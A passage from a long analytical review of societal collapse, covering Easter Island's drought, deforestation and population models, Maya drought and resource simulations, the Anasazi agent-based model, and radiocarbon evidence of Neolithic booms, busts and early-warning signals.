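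Large storms bring most of the island's rain, and their water contains less of the heavy form of hydrogen than other rain. Plants use hydrogen from rainwater to make leaf wax, which can survive for centuries in mud. Stein and colleagues measured wax from two crater wetlands, Rano Aroi and Rano Kao. In both, the share of heavy hydrogen rose sharply around 1550 and stayed high until at least the early 1700s. Using modern rainfall as a guide, they estimate that the island received 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year during this period than between 1200 and 1550. Today it gets about 1,100 millimetres a year. A drought from 2010 to 2017 cut annual rainfall by about 370 millimetres and helped dry out the crater lake at Rano Raraku, beside the main statue quarry.

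The timing of the rainfall change is more certain than its size. In the modern record, yearly rainfall explains only about a quarter of the variation in hydrogen isotope ratios, and evaporation from the lake at Rano Kao would exaggerate the signal there.

The drought coincided with social change. The building of statue platforms slowed after about 1550. Power had belonged to people who traced their descent to the first settlers, but now went to the winner of a new athletic ritual, the birdman contest. The spiritual centre moved from the quarry to Rano Kao, which still had fresh water. Stein and colleagues suggest that water shortages encouraged these changes, and argue that no population collapse is needed to explain them. They rely on the genetic, garden and radiocarbon studies for the claim that the population was stable, and do not test it themselves.

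If the population did fall somewhat after 1550, the drought could have caused the decline by drying out the fields, without any overshoot. If there was no decline, the islanders fed themselves through both a long drought and the loss of their forest, contrary to the models' assumptions.

### Who or what destroyed the palms

The forest disappeared gradually and at different times in different places. Palms vanished around Rano Aroi between about 1520 and 1620, but their decline around Rano Kao lasted from about 1350 to 1800. Common estimates for deforestation across the whole island run from the 1200s to about 1600 or 1650.

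Hunt and Lipo have long argued, most recently in 2025, that Polynesian rats were a major cause of the palm loss because they ate the nuts, so few young palms replaced the trees that people cut or burned. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork think people were the main cause, because they found many burnt palm remains and few nutshells with tooth marks. Diamond also rejects the rat explanation, writing in a reply reproduced in RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory* that "essentially all other archaeologists with active programs on Easter Island" consider Hunt and Lipo's conclusions wrong.

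The two explanations are compatible, since fire and axes kill grown trees while rats keep new ones from replacing them. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues consider a combination of the two likely. Rats also reached other Polynesian islands, so rats alone cannot explain why Easter Island lost so much more of its forest than some of those islands did.

In Brander and Taylor's equations, rats would lower the regrowth rate g, and halving g halves the equilibrium population even if people harvest as before. A modeller who attributes the slow regrowth entirely to the palm's biology and the loss of trees entirely to people will blame the islanders for damage that rats did.

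DiNapoli and colleagues find no evidence that palms were an important food, and argue that clearing them made room for gardens. If so, deforestation may have raised the island's carrying capacity, whereas in the models it always lowers carrying capacity. Lima and colleagues object that deforestation also caused erosion and reduced fresh water and soil nutrients. But they too see deforestation mainly as a result of the demand for farmland, and "not a cause in itself of population collapse".

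### The case for some decline

Several kinds of evidence suggest that parts of the island declined before 1722. Archaeologists can date tools made of obsidian, a volcanic glass, because a freshly cut surface slowly absorbs water. A 2015 study used such dates to compare land use in three areas. Live Science's *Easter Island's Demise May Have Surprising New Explanation* reports that changes in each area depended on its rain and soil. One area lay in the rain shadow of a volcano, and another was wetter but infertile. The third was rainy and fertile, and activity there increased until about 1690, remained steady past the first European visits, and did not decline until 1850 or later.

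*Easter Island Mystery*, published by one researcher's university, UC Santa Barbara, presents the same study as evidence that the population declined long before 1722. DiNapoli and colleagues, by contrast, cite an analysis of 428 obsidian dates from six areas that found no major decline across the island. Both can be right if people left the driest and poorest land for better places, in which case land use in one district is a poor guide to the total population.

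Researchers have a similar disagreement about the platforms on which the statues stand. In 2020 DiNapoli and colleagues dated construction at 11 platforms and concluded that building began soon after settlement and continued after 1722. Lima and colleagues point out that the pace of building in that study peaked around 1450 and slowed after 1550, much like their own population curve. In Scientific American's *Rethinking Easter Island's Historic 'Collapse'*, Jo Anne Van Tilburg, an archaeologist who has long worked on the statues, doubts that all the dates reflect construction. She also considers the idea of a single pre-contact crash a straw man, because Diamond described a series of destructive changes that European contact hastened.

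The second objection has some merit. A slow, partial decline that Europeans turned into a disaster would fit both the genomes and the radiocarbon record. But that would be much less dramatic than a loss of 80 to 90 percent of the population in the 1600s, and it would make Easter Island a weaker warning.

Lima and colleagues argue that climate and land use together reduced the population, but the timing is a problem. Their first decline runs from 1430 to 1550, and the sharp fall in rainfall that Stein and colleagues found comes at the end of that period. Climate could still have played some part, because the sediments at Rano Aroi show gradual drying from about 1300. Lima and colleagues also infer dry conditions on the island indirectly, from La Niña. In their own modern data, the index they use explains only about 12 percent of the variation in yearly rainfall, and other researchers have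 found no significant relationship. The second decline, from 1640 to 1700, fits the drought better but is less distinct than the first.

The case for a loss of social complexity is stronger. Lima and colleagues describe a shift around 1500 to a simpler political hierarchy that required less labour, while Stein and colleagues put the change in the late 1500s and early 1600s. Platform building faded over more than a century and continued in some form after European contact. By Tainter's standard, a loss that slow is a decline rather than a collapse. The islanders could also still organise contests and build a large ceremonial village for the birdman cult after the statue tradition weakened.

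### Models that fit more than one history

As the evidence changed, modellers revised their equations. In 2008 the mathematician William Basener and colleagues added rats to the model that Basener and Ross had published three years earlier. With V for the rat population, and units in which one unit of palms supports one person or one unit of rats, the equations are

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/R)

dV/dt = wV(1 − V/R)

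dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K)/(1 + eV) − hN.

The rats multiply at up to a rate w, and e measures how strongly they suppress palm regrowth. At equilibrium, N, V and R are all equal to

(g − h)/(g/K + eh).

If K is 20,000 units, g is 1 percent a year and each person harvests a fixed amount, h, of 0.0075 units a year, the island can support 5,000 people indefinitely without rats. If rats are present and 5,000 units of them are enough to halve regrowth, the equilibrium falls to 1,250 people and 1,250 units of palms, even though each person harvests no more than before.

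In these equations, rats depend entirely on palms, so their number falls as the forest shrinks, which eases the pressure on it. If rats had other food and their number stayed constant, the effective regrowth rate would be g/(1 + eV), and people and palms could coexist only if h were below that rate. With the same values, just 1,700 units of rats would be enough to destroy the forest.

Merico reports that the 2008 model supported Hunt's view that rats could have been the main cause of deforestation. The model shows that this is possible, but it is built on the assumption that rats suppress regrowth, so it cannot provide evidence that they did so on the real island. Later versions let people, rats and trees spread across the island. Making the rats more mobile turned stable coexistence into collapse, while letting the trees spread made the system more stable.

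Brandt and Merico (2015), in *The slow demise of Easter Island*, modified the rat model and added the diseases that Europeans brought. After 1722, people in the model can catch an infection and either die or recover. They asked which of three histories the model could reproduce: a crash before contact, a stable population that fell only after contact, or a slow decline that began before contact and that disease made worse.

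The model reproduced all three, and moving from one to another required changing only seven parameters, within fairly small ranges, apart from those that govern disease. The slow decline agreed best with the timing of deforestation inferred from charcoal dates, but neither of the others could be ruled out. A German press release from the news service idw nevertheless said that only a combination of overuse, disease and enslavement could satisfactorily explain the decline.

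If a model can fit both a crash and no crash, fitting either one does not test it. The known facts also constrain it only loosely, because they consist of little more than an approximate landing date, a few European population estimates and a rough timetable for the loss of the forest. Merico wrote of the earlier models that, if the island was settled late and its population levelled off at around 4,000, all applications based on an abrupt collapse "will turn out to be spectacularly ill-posed".

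Some versions of the models still conflict with the evidence, however. At Brander and Taylor's published rates, the palm forest could not have nearly gone by 1722 if people landed in 1200. A faster harvest would solve that problem but create another. If the palms were the resource and had disappeared by 1650, the model's population would have halved by 1722 because it had nothing left to harvest, in addition to any decline while the forest was thinning. The genetic evidence rules out a fall that deep in the 1600s.

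Brander and Taylor can avoid this contradiction because their resource, R, includes soil as well as forest. With that definition, R doesn't correspond to anything archaeologists have measured across the island. Pollen shows when the palms declined, but there is no comparable record of how much food the soil could produce.

A proper test would need values estimated independently of the population history, such as how fast the palms regrew with rats present, how much of the diet depended on the forest, and how much food the cleared land yielded. The model would then have to predict dates or proportions that were not used to fit it. Merico recommends agent-based models, which simulate individual households on a map of the island's soils and water. These could represent people moving from dry districts to fertile ones, which a model with a single population figure cannot. But they also have more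 adjustable parameters, so without independent measurements they would fit competing histories even more easily.

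## The Maya: resource models against the record of forests and drought

Bologna and Flores also applied their Easter Island harvest rate to the Maya city of Copán, and other modellers have simulated the Maya lowlands in much more detail. The Maya carved dates on their monuments, and caves nearby preserve a record of rainfall, so these models can be checked against more evidence than models of Easter Island.

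Between about 750 and 950, many large cities in the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, lost their kings and most of their people. Rulers stopped putting up dated monuments. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* describes a political disintegration that took about two centuries from 800 and left many centres largely empty by 1000. The Maya survived, and cities in the drier north grew as the southern ones emptied. According to *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize*, one community kept farming wetlands and fishing after people had left the nearby upland cities.

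The southern lowlands therefore lost both social complexity and population, but the Maya did not die out. The basic models describe a different kind of collapse, because they follow a single closed population that can shrink only if deaths exceed births. The Maya could walk to another city, so an abandoned city may have emptied through famine, emigration or both. In Brandeis University's *How Did Ancient Maya Civilization End?*, the archaeologists Golden and Scherer describe a gradual process with different causes in different places.

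### Easter Island's harvest rate at Copán

Copán, in western Honduras, had almost 20,000 people at its height and 5,000 after a decline in the ninth century, according to the figures that Bologna and Flores used. They assumed that societies with similar technology harvest at a similar rate, so they applied the 1.1 to 3.3 millionths per person per year that they had estimated for Easter Island. With 5,000 people, their formula for the duration of the decline gives

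1/(0.0000033 × 5,000) ≈ 60 years and 1/(0.0000011 × 5,000) ≈ 180 years.

The historical figure is about 100 years, and Bologna and Flores conclude that their model is consistent with the data.

This is a weak test because it compares a single number with a range whose upper end is three times its lower end. The harvest rate also adds almost nothing to the prediction. Bologna and Flores had calculated that rate from 3,000 people and 100 to 300 years of deforestation on Easter Island, so the Copán result is those durations multiplied by 3,000/5,000. In addition, the formula estimates how long a forest takes to disappear, whereas the 100 years refer to a fall in population.

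The result depends on the population used in the formula. It also depends on the size of the forest, because the harvest rate is the fraction of the whole stock that one person removes. Bologna and Flores's rates imply that each person on Easter Island, which covers 160 square kilometres, cleared about 180 to 530 square metres a year. A person at Copán who cleared the same area of a larger forest would have removed a smaller fraction of it.

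| Assumption | Predicted duration |
|---|---|
| 5,000 people, as published | 60–180 years |
| 12,500 people, halfway through the decline | 24–73 years |
| 20,000 people, the peak | 15–45 years |
| 5,000 people with 500 km² of forest | 190–570 years |
| 5,000 people with 50 km² of forest | 19–57 years |

Only the published version includes 100 years.

Evidence from Copán itself raises a more basic problem. Abrams and Rue (1988), in *The causes and consequences of deforestation among the prehistoric Maya*, argued from pollen and settlement surveys that people cleared much of the upland pine forest before and during the city's abandonment, mostly for household firewood, and that this sped up erosion. *Evidence of deforestation* (2011), a blog post on their later work, describes a slow decline in which the population peaked around 850, halved by 1000, fell to a quarter of its peak by about 1150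 and was gone by 1200.

McNeil and colleagues disputed both findings in 2010. *Deforestation* (2011), another post on the same blog, explains that the oldest mud in Abrams and Rue's core dates from about 1010, at least a century after the city's political system had failed. McNeil and colleagues argued that the decline only appeared slow because of an error in the method used to date artefacts. A longer core they analysed showed tree cover increasing in the centuries before the collapse.

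Neither account fits Bologna and Flores's test, because the population fell too slowly if Abrams and Rue are right, and nobody had stripped the forest if McNeil and colleagues are right. Live Science's *Genomes from ancient Maya people reveal collapse of population and civilization* reports that the genomes of seven people from Copán indicate a sharp fall in population around 1,200 years ago, though not extinction. That fits an early decline better than a peak in 850, but seven genomes are too few to date the fall closely.

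### Drought as an outside shock

The simplest way to add a drought to a resource model is to change one of its rates for a few years. For example, a ten-year drought could halve the number of people each unit of stock can feed in the invented society in Bologna and Flores's equations, which peaks at 3,150 people in year 225. In year 100, when 700 people live on a stock that could support 8,650, this drought leaves the population only about 2 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. At the peak, it cuts the population by about a sixth. Overuse and drought can therefore be compatible explanations, since overuse can make an otherwise tolerable drought deadly.

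Kuil, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Conceptualizing socio-hydrological drought processes*, built a fuller model of this interaction, with the city of Tikal in northern Guatemala in mind. It follows five quantities: stored water, population, reservoir capacity, people's memory of how full their stores have been, and the society's vulnerability. Rain wets the soil, crops use the water, and a dry soil reduces the harvest. Let B be the harvest divided by what people need, minus one, so that B is −0.2 when the harvest is 20 percent too small. Vulnerability V runs from 0 to 1 and changes at a monthly rate of

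dV/dt = −B(V − min(0, B))(1 − V).

A steady 20 percent shortfall raises vulnerability, V, from 0 to 0.9 in about a year and a half, while a 10 percent shortfall takes about three and a half years. Vulnerability multiplies the death rate by 1 + 4.5V¹⁵, which is 1.16 when V is 0.8 and 5.5 when V is 1.

In the model, people respond to vulnerability by building reservoirs, though they stop in a full crisis and slow down if existing reservoirs are well below capacity. In a run without reservoirs, a drought that starts in 829 causes a moderate loss, and the population recovers almost completely before running into trouble again around 935. In the run with reservoirs, people begin building after a drought in 665 and build much faster from about 790. The extra water allows the population to grow larger, but then the reservoirs run dry and the population falls by about 80 percent. Stored water works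 much like stored wealth in HANDY, postponing the shortage and making it worse.

Kuil and colleagues compare the two runs with what happened at Tikal, which emptied, and at smaller places such as Barton Ramie in Belize, where people stayed. The difference between the runs' outcomes is the model's most useful result, because the runs differ only in their reservoirs.

The size and date of the crash are less informative. Without the vulnerability factor, hunger shrinks the population by at most 1.4 percent a year, so an 80 percent loss would take more than a century. That factor causes the abrupt fall, and Kuil and colleagues chose its values so that only a lasting shortage would trigger a crash. They did not base the values on records of famine deaths. They also set the land's capacity to match a low estimate of population density, 170 people per square kilometre, and tuned the building rate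 to the period when Tikal built its reservoirs. The dry years are an input taken from a cave record. If the run starts with 80 people per square kilometre instead of 20, which the evidence also allows, a similar crash comes about 50 years earlier or 60 to 100 years later.

Kuil and colleagues found that the size of the loss also depends on how sensitive the crop is to drought, and they used a value for maize. But the Maya also grew root crops such as sweet potatoes and cassava, according to Brandeis University, and these would have softened the effect of a maize failure. On the other hand, the model leaves out water contamination. *Molecular genetic and geochemical assays reveal severe contamination of drinking water reservoirs* reports that two of Tikal's largest reservoirs contained high levels of mercury and of bacteria known to produce deadly toxins. The city could therefore have run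 short of safe drinking water even with plenty of water in its reservoirs.

### MayaSim and the trade network

Kuil and colleagues model one patch of land without trade. MayaSim, which Scott Heckbert introduced in 2013, simulates settlements across about 516,000 square kilometres of Central America for about 1,300 years. In the model, rainfall varies between 20 percent above normal and 10 percent below in a regular cycle of about 112 years. Forest can be mature, regrowing or cleared. Cropped soil loses 1.5 percent of its productivity every two years.

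Each settlement earns income from its fields, from natural resources such as timber and fresh water, and from trade with other settlements. Trade brings in more income when the network is larger, and settlements at the centre of the network earn the most from it. Higher income per person reduces deaths and emigration, and people who emigrate establish new settlements.

In the published model runs, small clusters of settlements gradually join into one network. At the network's height, farmland covers about 70 percent of the region and mature forest about 10 percent. Then, without any unusual drought, soil loss shrinks some of the settlements that hold the network together. Trade fails across the region, and the centre empties while a few towns survive at the network's former edge. The forest later recovers, but worn-out soil and the loss of the trade network keep people from resettling the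 centre.

Heckbert tuned the model to produce phases like those of Maya history. Thousands of trial runs showed that a large peak appears only in a narrow range of settings, especially for soil loss and the rising value of trade. The survival of settlements at the edge is better evidence for the model, because no rule makes the centre empty first. However, Heckbert left a comparison with excavated settlements to later work.

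Heckbert and two colleagues later used MayaSim to ask whether the society could have avoided collapse. *Achieving Sustainable Societies* concludes that neither collapse nor sustainability was inevitable. This holds for the simulated society, but the model produces a boom only under such particular settings that the result is weak evidence about the choices open to real Maya rulers.

### Farming intensity and monuments

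Roman, Palmer and Brede (2017), in *The dynamics of human-environment interactions in the collapse of the Classic Maya*, argue that there is too little data to justify a highly detailed model, and note that a 40-variable simulation from 1977 implied an average Maya lifespan of 13 years. Their own model has 1,000 square kilometres of farmland and three occupations. Swidden farmers clear a plot, crop it briefly and leave it fallow for about twenty years; intensive farmers harvest every year; and builders put up monuments.

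Let N be the total population, Nₛ the swidden farmers, Nᵢ the intensive farmers, and R the land's food-producing capacity, with a maximum K of 100,000 hectares. In normal rainfall, the food per person, relative to need, is

n = (Nₛ + 20Nᵢ)/N × (1 − e^(−5R/K)),

and the land changes by

dR/dt = 0.045R(1 − R/K) − 0.0035nN.

While land is plentiful, each farmer harvests a nearly fixed amount, as in Basener and Ross's model. When land is scarce, each farmer's harvest is proportional to the land that remains, as in Bologna and Flores's model. The population grows when n is above 1. When n passes about 2, swidden farmers start to become builders, and they return to farming when food runs short.

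Roman and colleagues fitted the model to a reconstruction of population growth and to counts of dated monuments. In the best match, 73 percent of each new generation takes up intensive farming after a sudden change in 550. The population then climbs to about 100 people per square kilometre, exhausts the land and declines. Without the change, the population grows only modestly. In the model, a small advantage for intensive farming leads to a steady state, and a large one leads to wide swings in population.

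The date of 550 is the one that best fits the data, which include the rapid growth of the Late Classic period. Roman and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a prediction and note that it coincides with the start of that period, which Kuil and colleagues date to 600. The share of 73 percent is no better confirmed. Roman and colleagues compare it with an estimate that at least 70 percent of the Maya farmed, but that estimate covers farming of every kind.

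The number 20 in the food equation is harder to defend. Land cropped every year instead of once in twenty years may yield up to twenty times as much per hectare, but the model applies that increase to output per worker. Boserup expected each hour of work to produce less as cropping became more frequent. With a smaller increase, the boom would be smaller and might not end in a crash.

The model's death rate is also unrealistic. The published equations set it at 0.0014n^(−0.08) a year, where n is food supply as a fraction of need, so people with just enough food would live for about 700 years on average. Cutting their food to a thousandth of what they need raises the death rate only from 0.14 to 0.24 percent a year. In a rough numerical solution, the land falls below a millionth of its capacity by the year 900, yet the population shrinks by only about half a percent a year. The model can therefore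 match the population record even when its food supply is impossible.

This also undermines the paper's best-known conclusion, that researchers may have overestimated the role of drought. Roman and colleagues halved the rainfall from 800 onwards and found little change in the population. But their model could not have shown a deadly drought even if there was one, because halving everyone's food raises the death rate by just 6 percent in their equations, and by 800 so little productive land is left that rainfall hardly affects food per person.

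### What the caves and lakes record

James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, dated individual failed rainy seasons using a stalagmite that grew about a millimetre a year in a cave in northwest Yucatán. Wet-season rain contains less of the heavy form of oxygen, and the stalagmite preserves this difference. The researchers took about twelve samples from each year's growth, enough to separate wet seasons from dry ones. An earlier record from another stalagmite in the same cave had only about one measurement a year.

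Researchers found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the wet season failed for at least three years in a row. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, compared with a maximum of ten in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900. The length of each drought is nearly exact, but all the dates could be up to six years too early or too late.

Nearby cities fared differently. The known inscriptions at Uxmal date only from 895 to 907, and its political system probably ended around 950, soon after the longest drought. Chichén Itzá flourished into the late 900s, perhaps because it could collect tribute and import maize from a wide area. Since Chichén Itzá survived the drought, drought only partly explains Uxmal's fall.

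The stalagmite comes from the north, and its record starts after much of the southern decline, so it cannot show what began that decline. It can still help assess Kuil and colleagues' model, which takes its rainfall figures from the earlier stalagmite study. The two records agree on several dry periods. But the earlier study converted oxygen values into amounts of rain, which James and colleagues warn is unsafe because water mixes on its way into the cave and mutes the signal. The timing of the droughts in Kuil's model is therefore more reliable than their severity.

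*Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* reports evidence from a cave farther south, in Belize, of severe drought and less predictable rainy seasons between 700 and 800, as the first southern polities were breaking up. Farmers who had to plant before the rains could lose a crop if the rain came late, even if the yearly total was normal. Models driven by average yearly rainfall omit this risk, as does Kuil's, which spreads each year's total over the months in a fixed pattern.

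The clearest evidence against local drought as the sole cause of the decline comes from Itzan, in the southwest lowlands. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, measured traces of human faeces, smoke and leaf wax in mud from a single lake. The faecal and fire markers dropped abruptly between about 810 and 950, which suggests that people died or left. But the hydrogen isotope ratio in the leaf wax, which reflects rainfall and evaporation, showed no drought. It varied by 22 parts per thousand over the whole record, compared with 44 and 55 at two lakes to the northeast where researchers have found dry periods.

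### Climate, land use and politics

Drought probably contributed to the decline in some places. James and colleagues report that famines after droughts in colonial Yucatán killed an estimated 20 to 50 percent of the Maya population, so losses on that scale are possible without a resource collapse. But drought cannot be the direct cause at Itzan, and Roman and colleagues cite evidence that early signs of decline also appeared in areas with good water supplies. A drought elsewhere could still have harmed such places through war, refugees or lost trade.

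Land use and climate are also hard to separate. Columbia University's State of the Planet describes research suggesting that the Maya made a naturally drying climate drier by clearing forest. If so, drought was partly a result of resource use, and a model that treats it as an outside shock leaves out a feedback.

Recent population estimates do not settle the argument. *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows* (Plaisance, 2025) reports an estimate based on lidar, an aerial laser survey that can map ruins under forest. A population that large would have put more pressure on the land, but it would also mean that Maya farming was more productive than models fitted to older, lower estimates assume.

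Politics and trade help explain why people did not return. Unused land recovers within decades in the model by Roman and colleagues, who note that the region's environment is in good condition today. In Kuil's model, the population grows again after the drought, but Tikal's actual population never recovered. *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands* argues that damaged land and a drier climate coincided with a shift in trade from routes across the peninsula to sea routes around it. Conflict grew, rulers lost control and people moved away. Once trade moved to the coast, the inland cities had less to offer, even after the forest and soil recovered.

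## Evidence from many past societies

Modellers chose Easter Island and the Maya because their collapses were already famous, so neither case can show how often societies outgrow their resources. Studies of whole regions, including places not known for disaster, are a better guide. Most of these studies rely on building activity, radiocarbon dates or how long governments lasted, and few include data on the resource itself.

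### A simulated valley in Arizona

Ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples lived and farmed maize in Long House Valley in north-eastern Arizona until about 1300. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) simulated the valley's 96 square kilometres from 800 to 1350. Their model is agent-based, like MayaSim, but follows households instead of settlements. They used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

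A simulated household has five people, needs 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store two years' supply. Each April it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects based on the previous year's. If the total is too small, the household moves to the nearest free plot that can feed it and settles within about a kilometre of the field, close to water if possible. If no plot is good enough, it leaves the valley. Once a household is 16 years old, it has a one-in-eight chance each year of splitting when a daughter marries, and it dies out after about 30 years.

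An earlier version of the model produced far too many people. Axtell and colleagues then adjusted eight parameters to match the estimated number of households in each year. Six set how long households last, when they stop splitting and how often they split, and two set the average harvest and how much harvests vary. The best fit cut the average harvest to 60 percent of its original value and quadrupled the variation. The simulated population then followed the record closely, though it was too low for the first two centuries and somewhat too high at its peak just after 1100. The simulated settlements also shifted northwards, as the real ones had.

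Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and found that its fit depends on the two harvest settings. Modelling household behaviour improved the fit only modestly, compared with assuming that the valley always held as many households as it could feed. The table below uses the paper's yields to help show why. It estimates the share of one-hectare plots in the northern and middle valley that could feed a household, assuming that soil quality follows a bell curve with the variation setting as its standard deviation.

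| Conditions | Original settings | Lower average harvest only | Lower average and more variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 0.2% | None | 0.2% |
| Normal year | 60% | None | 6% |
| Very wet year | Over 99% | 6% | 35% |

Reducing the average harvest alone would have left this land unable to feed anyone in a normal year. Greater variation in harvests adds a few excellent plots, whose number depends on the weather. A well-fed household founds almost two new households in its lifetime. The population can therefore grow by nearly 3 percent a year, and it soon reaches the limit of what the land can feed. As a result, the simulated history mostly follows the climate record, scaled by two numbers that Axtell and colleagues chose to match the population estimates.

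Farming never exhausts the soil in this model, so the model has no overshoot of the kind in Brander and Taylor's. It is evidence that changing harvests could have caused most of the valley's ups and downs without overuse of the soil.

Changing harvests do not explain the valley's final abandonment, however. In the simulation, the north of the valley could still feed a reduced but substantial population after 1300, when the real valley was empty. Simulated households leave only when they cannot find enough land, not because their neighbours have left. Axtell and colleagues suggest that social ties or opportunities elsewhere drew the remaining people away, or that too few people remained to maintain their institutions. Disease may also have killed more people than the model indicates.

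The population record is itself an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of house sites in use at a given time by five (Diamond, 2002, *Life with the artificial Anasazi*). Errors in dating the houses would change the population curve, and a model with different household rules might fit it equally well.

*Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* reports that the population of the larger central Mesa Verde region grew from a few thousand around 600 to about 26,000 by 1260. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* reports that in a simple household simulation of the region, people reach the limit of their food supply around 1000. Simulated households can do little to intensify production, but real ones learned to grind and cook maize more efficiently and raised more turkeys as game became scarce. This fits Boserup's theory, but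 it also meant that the region had more people than ever shortly before the severe drought of the late 1200s, when the farmers left.

### Booms and busts after farming reached Europe

In 2013 the archaeologist Stephen Shennan and colleagues studied 12 regions of western Europe, from Ireland to southern Germany. They picked major areas of early farming, not places known for a collapse. They summed 7,944 radiocarbon dates into a curve for each region and compared each curve with 50,000 simulations of steady growth.

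In ten of the 12 regions, activity rose above the steady-growth trend when farming arrived and later dropped back. The curves suggest that the population in most regions fell by 30 to 60 percent at some point, about as much as historians estimate for the Black Death. No region averages more than 17 dates per century, which is no more than in the main Easter Island study, so the fall in any single region is uncertain, but the similar pattern across ten regions is stronger evidence.

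Shennan and colleagues found little connection between population and climate. Most comparisons of the population curves with seven climate records showed no correlation. The few correlations were about equally strong at every time lag, which suggests a shared long-term trend rather than bad weather followed by a decline. Jutland, the Danish islands and the southern tip of Sweden have very similar weather today, yet the population history of the Danish islands differed from that of the other two. But several of the climate records come from northern Scandinavia and the North Atlantic, so they could easily miss a drought in central Germany or the Paris Basin.

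The researchers suggest soil exhaustion, overly rapid growth or disease as possible causes, but call these speculative. They also looked for the regular cycles that an internal cause might produce, and found none. The absence of such cycles is weak evidence against overshoot, because they searched for cycles of up to 1,000 years, and a cycle in Brander and Taylor's Easter Island run takes almost 1,500.

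Cemetery evidence supports the population boom more clearly than the bust. A high proportion of young people in a cemetery usually indicates high birth rates. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that the cemetery record broadly agrees with radiocarbon dates, but its later dip is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Pollen is better evidence of a real decline. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, and at around the same time or slightly earlier in Denmark and southern Sweden, presumably because farmers had abandoned fields and pastures. Forests also returned after the Black Death, so regrowth can show that people had gone but not whether they had starved, moved away or died of disease.

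Researchers still disagree about how general the boom-and-bust pattern is. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a boom in most regions after the first farmers arrived, followed by a decline within a few hundred years. Complexity Science Hub's *POPULATION HAS NOT ONLY GROWN* puts the decline in central Europe 300 to 500 years after settlement and reports that people abandoned some regions almost completely. But the population estimates in *Tracing long-term demographic changes* show no steep fall in central Europe or southern Scandinavia after a long rise. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)* finds that part of central Europe had a boom around 3550 BC and a marked decline from about 3050 BC.

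The size of the study area may explain some of this disagreement. If people move from one valley to another, the first has a bust and the second has a boom, while the regional total hardly changes. Emigration is less likely to explain the declines in Ireland, Scotland and southern England, which happened at roughly the same time.

The role of climate also remains open. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* finds that population across Europe rose and fell in step with solar activity. But solar activity also affects the amount of radiocarbon in the air, so the match could be another artefact of calibration.

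### Slower recovery as a warning sign

A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks. Suppose a fraction φ of each year's deviation from normal remains the next year, and new random shocks have variance σ²:

x(next year) = φx(this year) + random shock

The correlation between one year and the next is then φ, and the variance of the deviations is

σ²/(1 − φ²).

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Ecologists therefore look for rises in both φ and the variance, which they call early-warning signals.

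Downey and colleagues looked for these signals in radiocarbon records from nine early farming regions of Europe. The data included more than 2,000 sites and 13,000 dated items, according to IFLScience. In seven of the nine regions, both measures rose before the population fell. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports that the signals also helped to predict which communities collapsed.

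Radiocarbon records are poorly suited to this test. Each date is spread over many possible years, so neighbouring years in the summed curve resemble each other even if the real population changed abruptly. Downey and colleagues used simulations to argue that dating and sampling errors were unlikely to explain the signals. A useful warning must also be rare in regions where no collapse followed, and nine regions are too few to establish that.

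In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) had much more precise data. They used wood from archaeological sites to count the trees that Pueblo builders felled each year. Building slumped five times between 500 and 1300. Some of these slumps coincided with changes in settlement, architecture and pottery, but less building does not necessarily mean fewer people.

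The year-to-year correlation rose before four of the five slumps, and the variance rose too. Scheffer and colleagues estimate a 0.4 percent probability that such consistent rises in correlation would occur by chance. Bad years for maize happened throughout the record, often without a slump. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that drought was more likely to cause upheaval when a society had already lost resilience, perhaps through crowding, depleted land, inequality or violence.

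The growing number of trees could explain part of the result, because the researchers looked for signals while building was increasing. Random variation in a count gets larger as the count rises, and it also hides real correlation when the count is small. If m is the average number of dated trees a year, and v is the variance of the real fluctuations as a fraction of that average squared, the measured correlation is approximately

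φ × vm/(1 + vm).

If the real correlation stays at 0.6 and building typically fluctuates by 20 percent (v = 0.04), the measured correlation rises from 0.17 to 0.48 as the yearly count rises from 10 to 100, even though the society's resilience has not changed. Scheffer and colleagues compared their results with 1,000 randomised series, but the average properties of those series stay the same throughout, so the comparison does not rule out this effect.

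No clear warning preceded the most drastic of the five events, the departure of the region's remaining farmers in the late 1200s. Correlation and variance moved erratically in the short period before it. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the series may be too short and noisy to show a trend, but they think it more likely that outside pressures, including the drought, caused the departure.

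In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) used a different measure and found that settlement sizes became more varied before two transformations in the Southwest. But a society can collapse without such signals. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* gives examples from ecological models in which the standard indicators fail.

If the signals are genuine, they would fit Taylor's model, which has a tipping point, but they would be poor evidence for Brander and Taylor's model, because its equilibrium stays stable throughout the decline.

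### Frequent downturns and recovery

A society might also learn from earlier crises. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They defined a downturn as a period when a region's summed radiocarbon curve fell significantly below the level expected under steady growth. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

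They measured how well a population withstood a downturn with a resistance score. If activity fell by a fraction d, the score simplifies to

(1 − d)/(1 + d).

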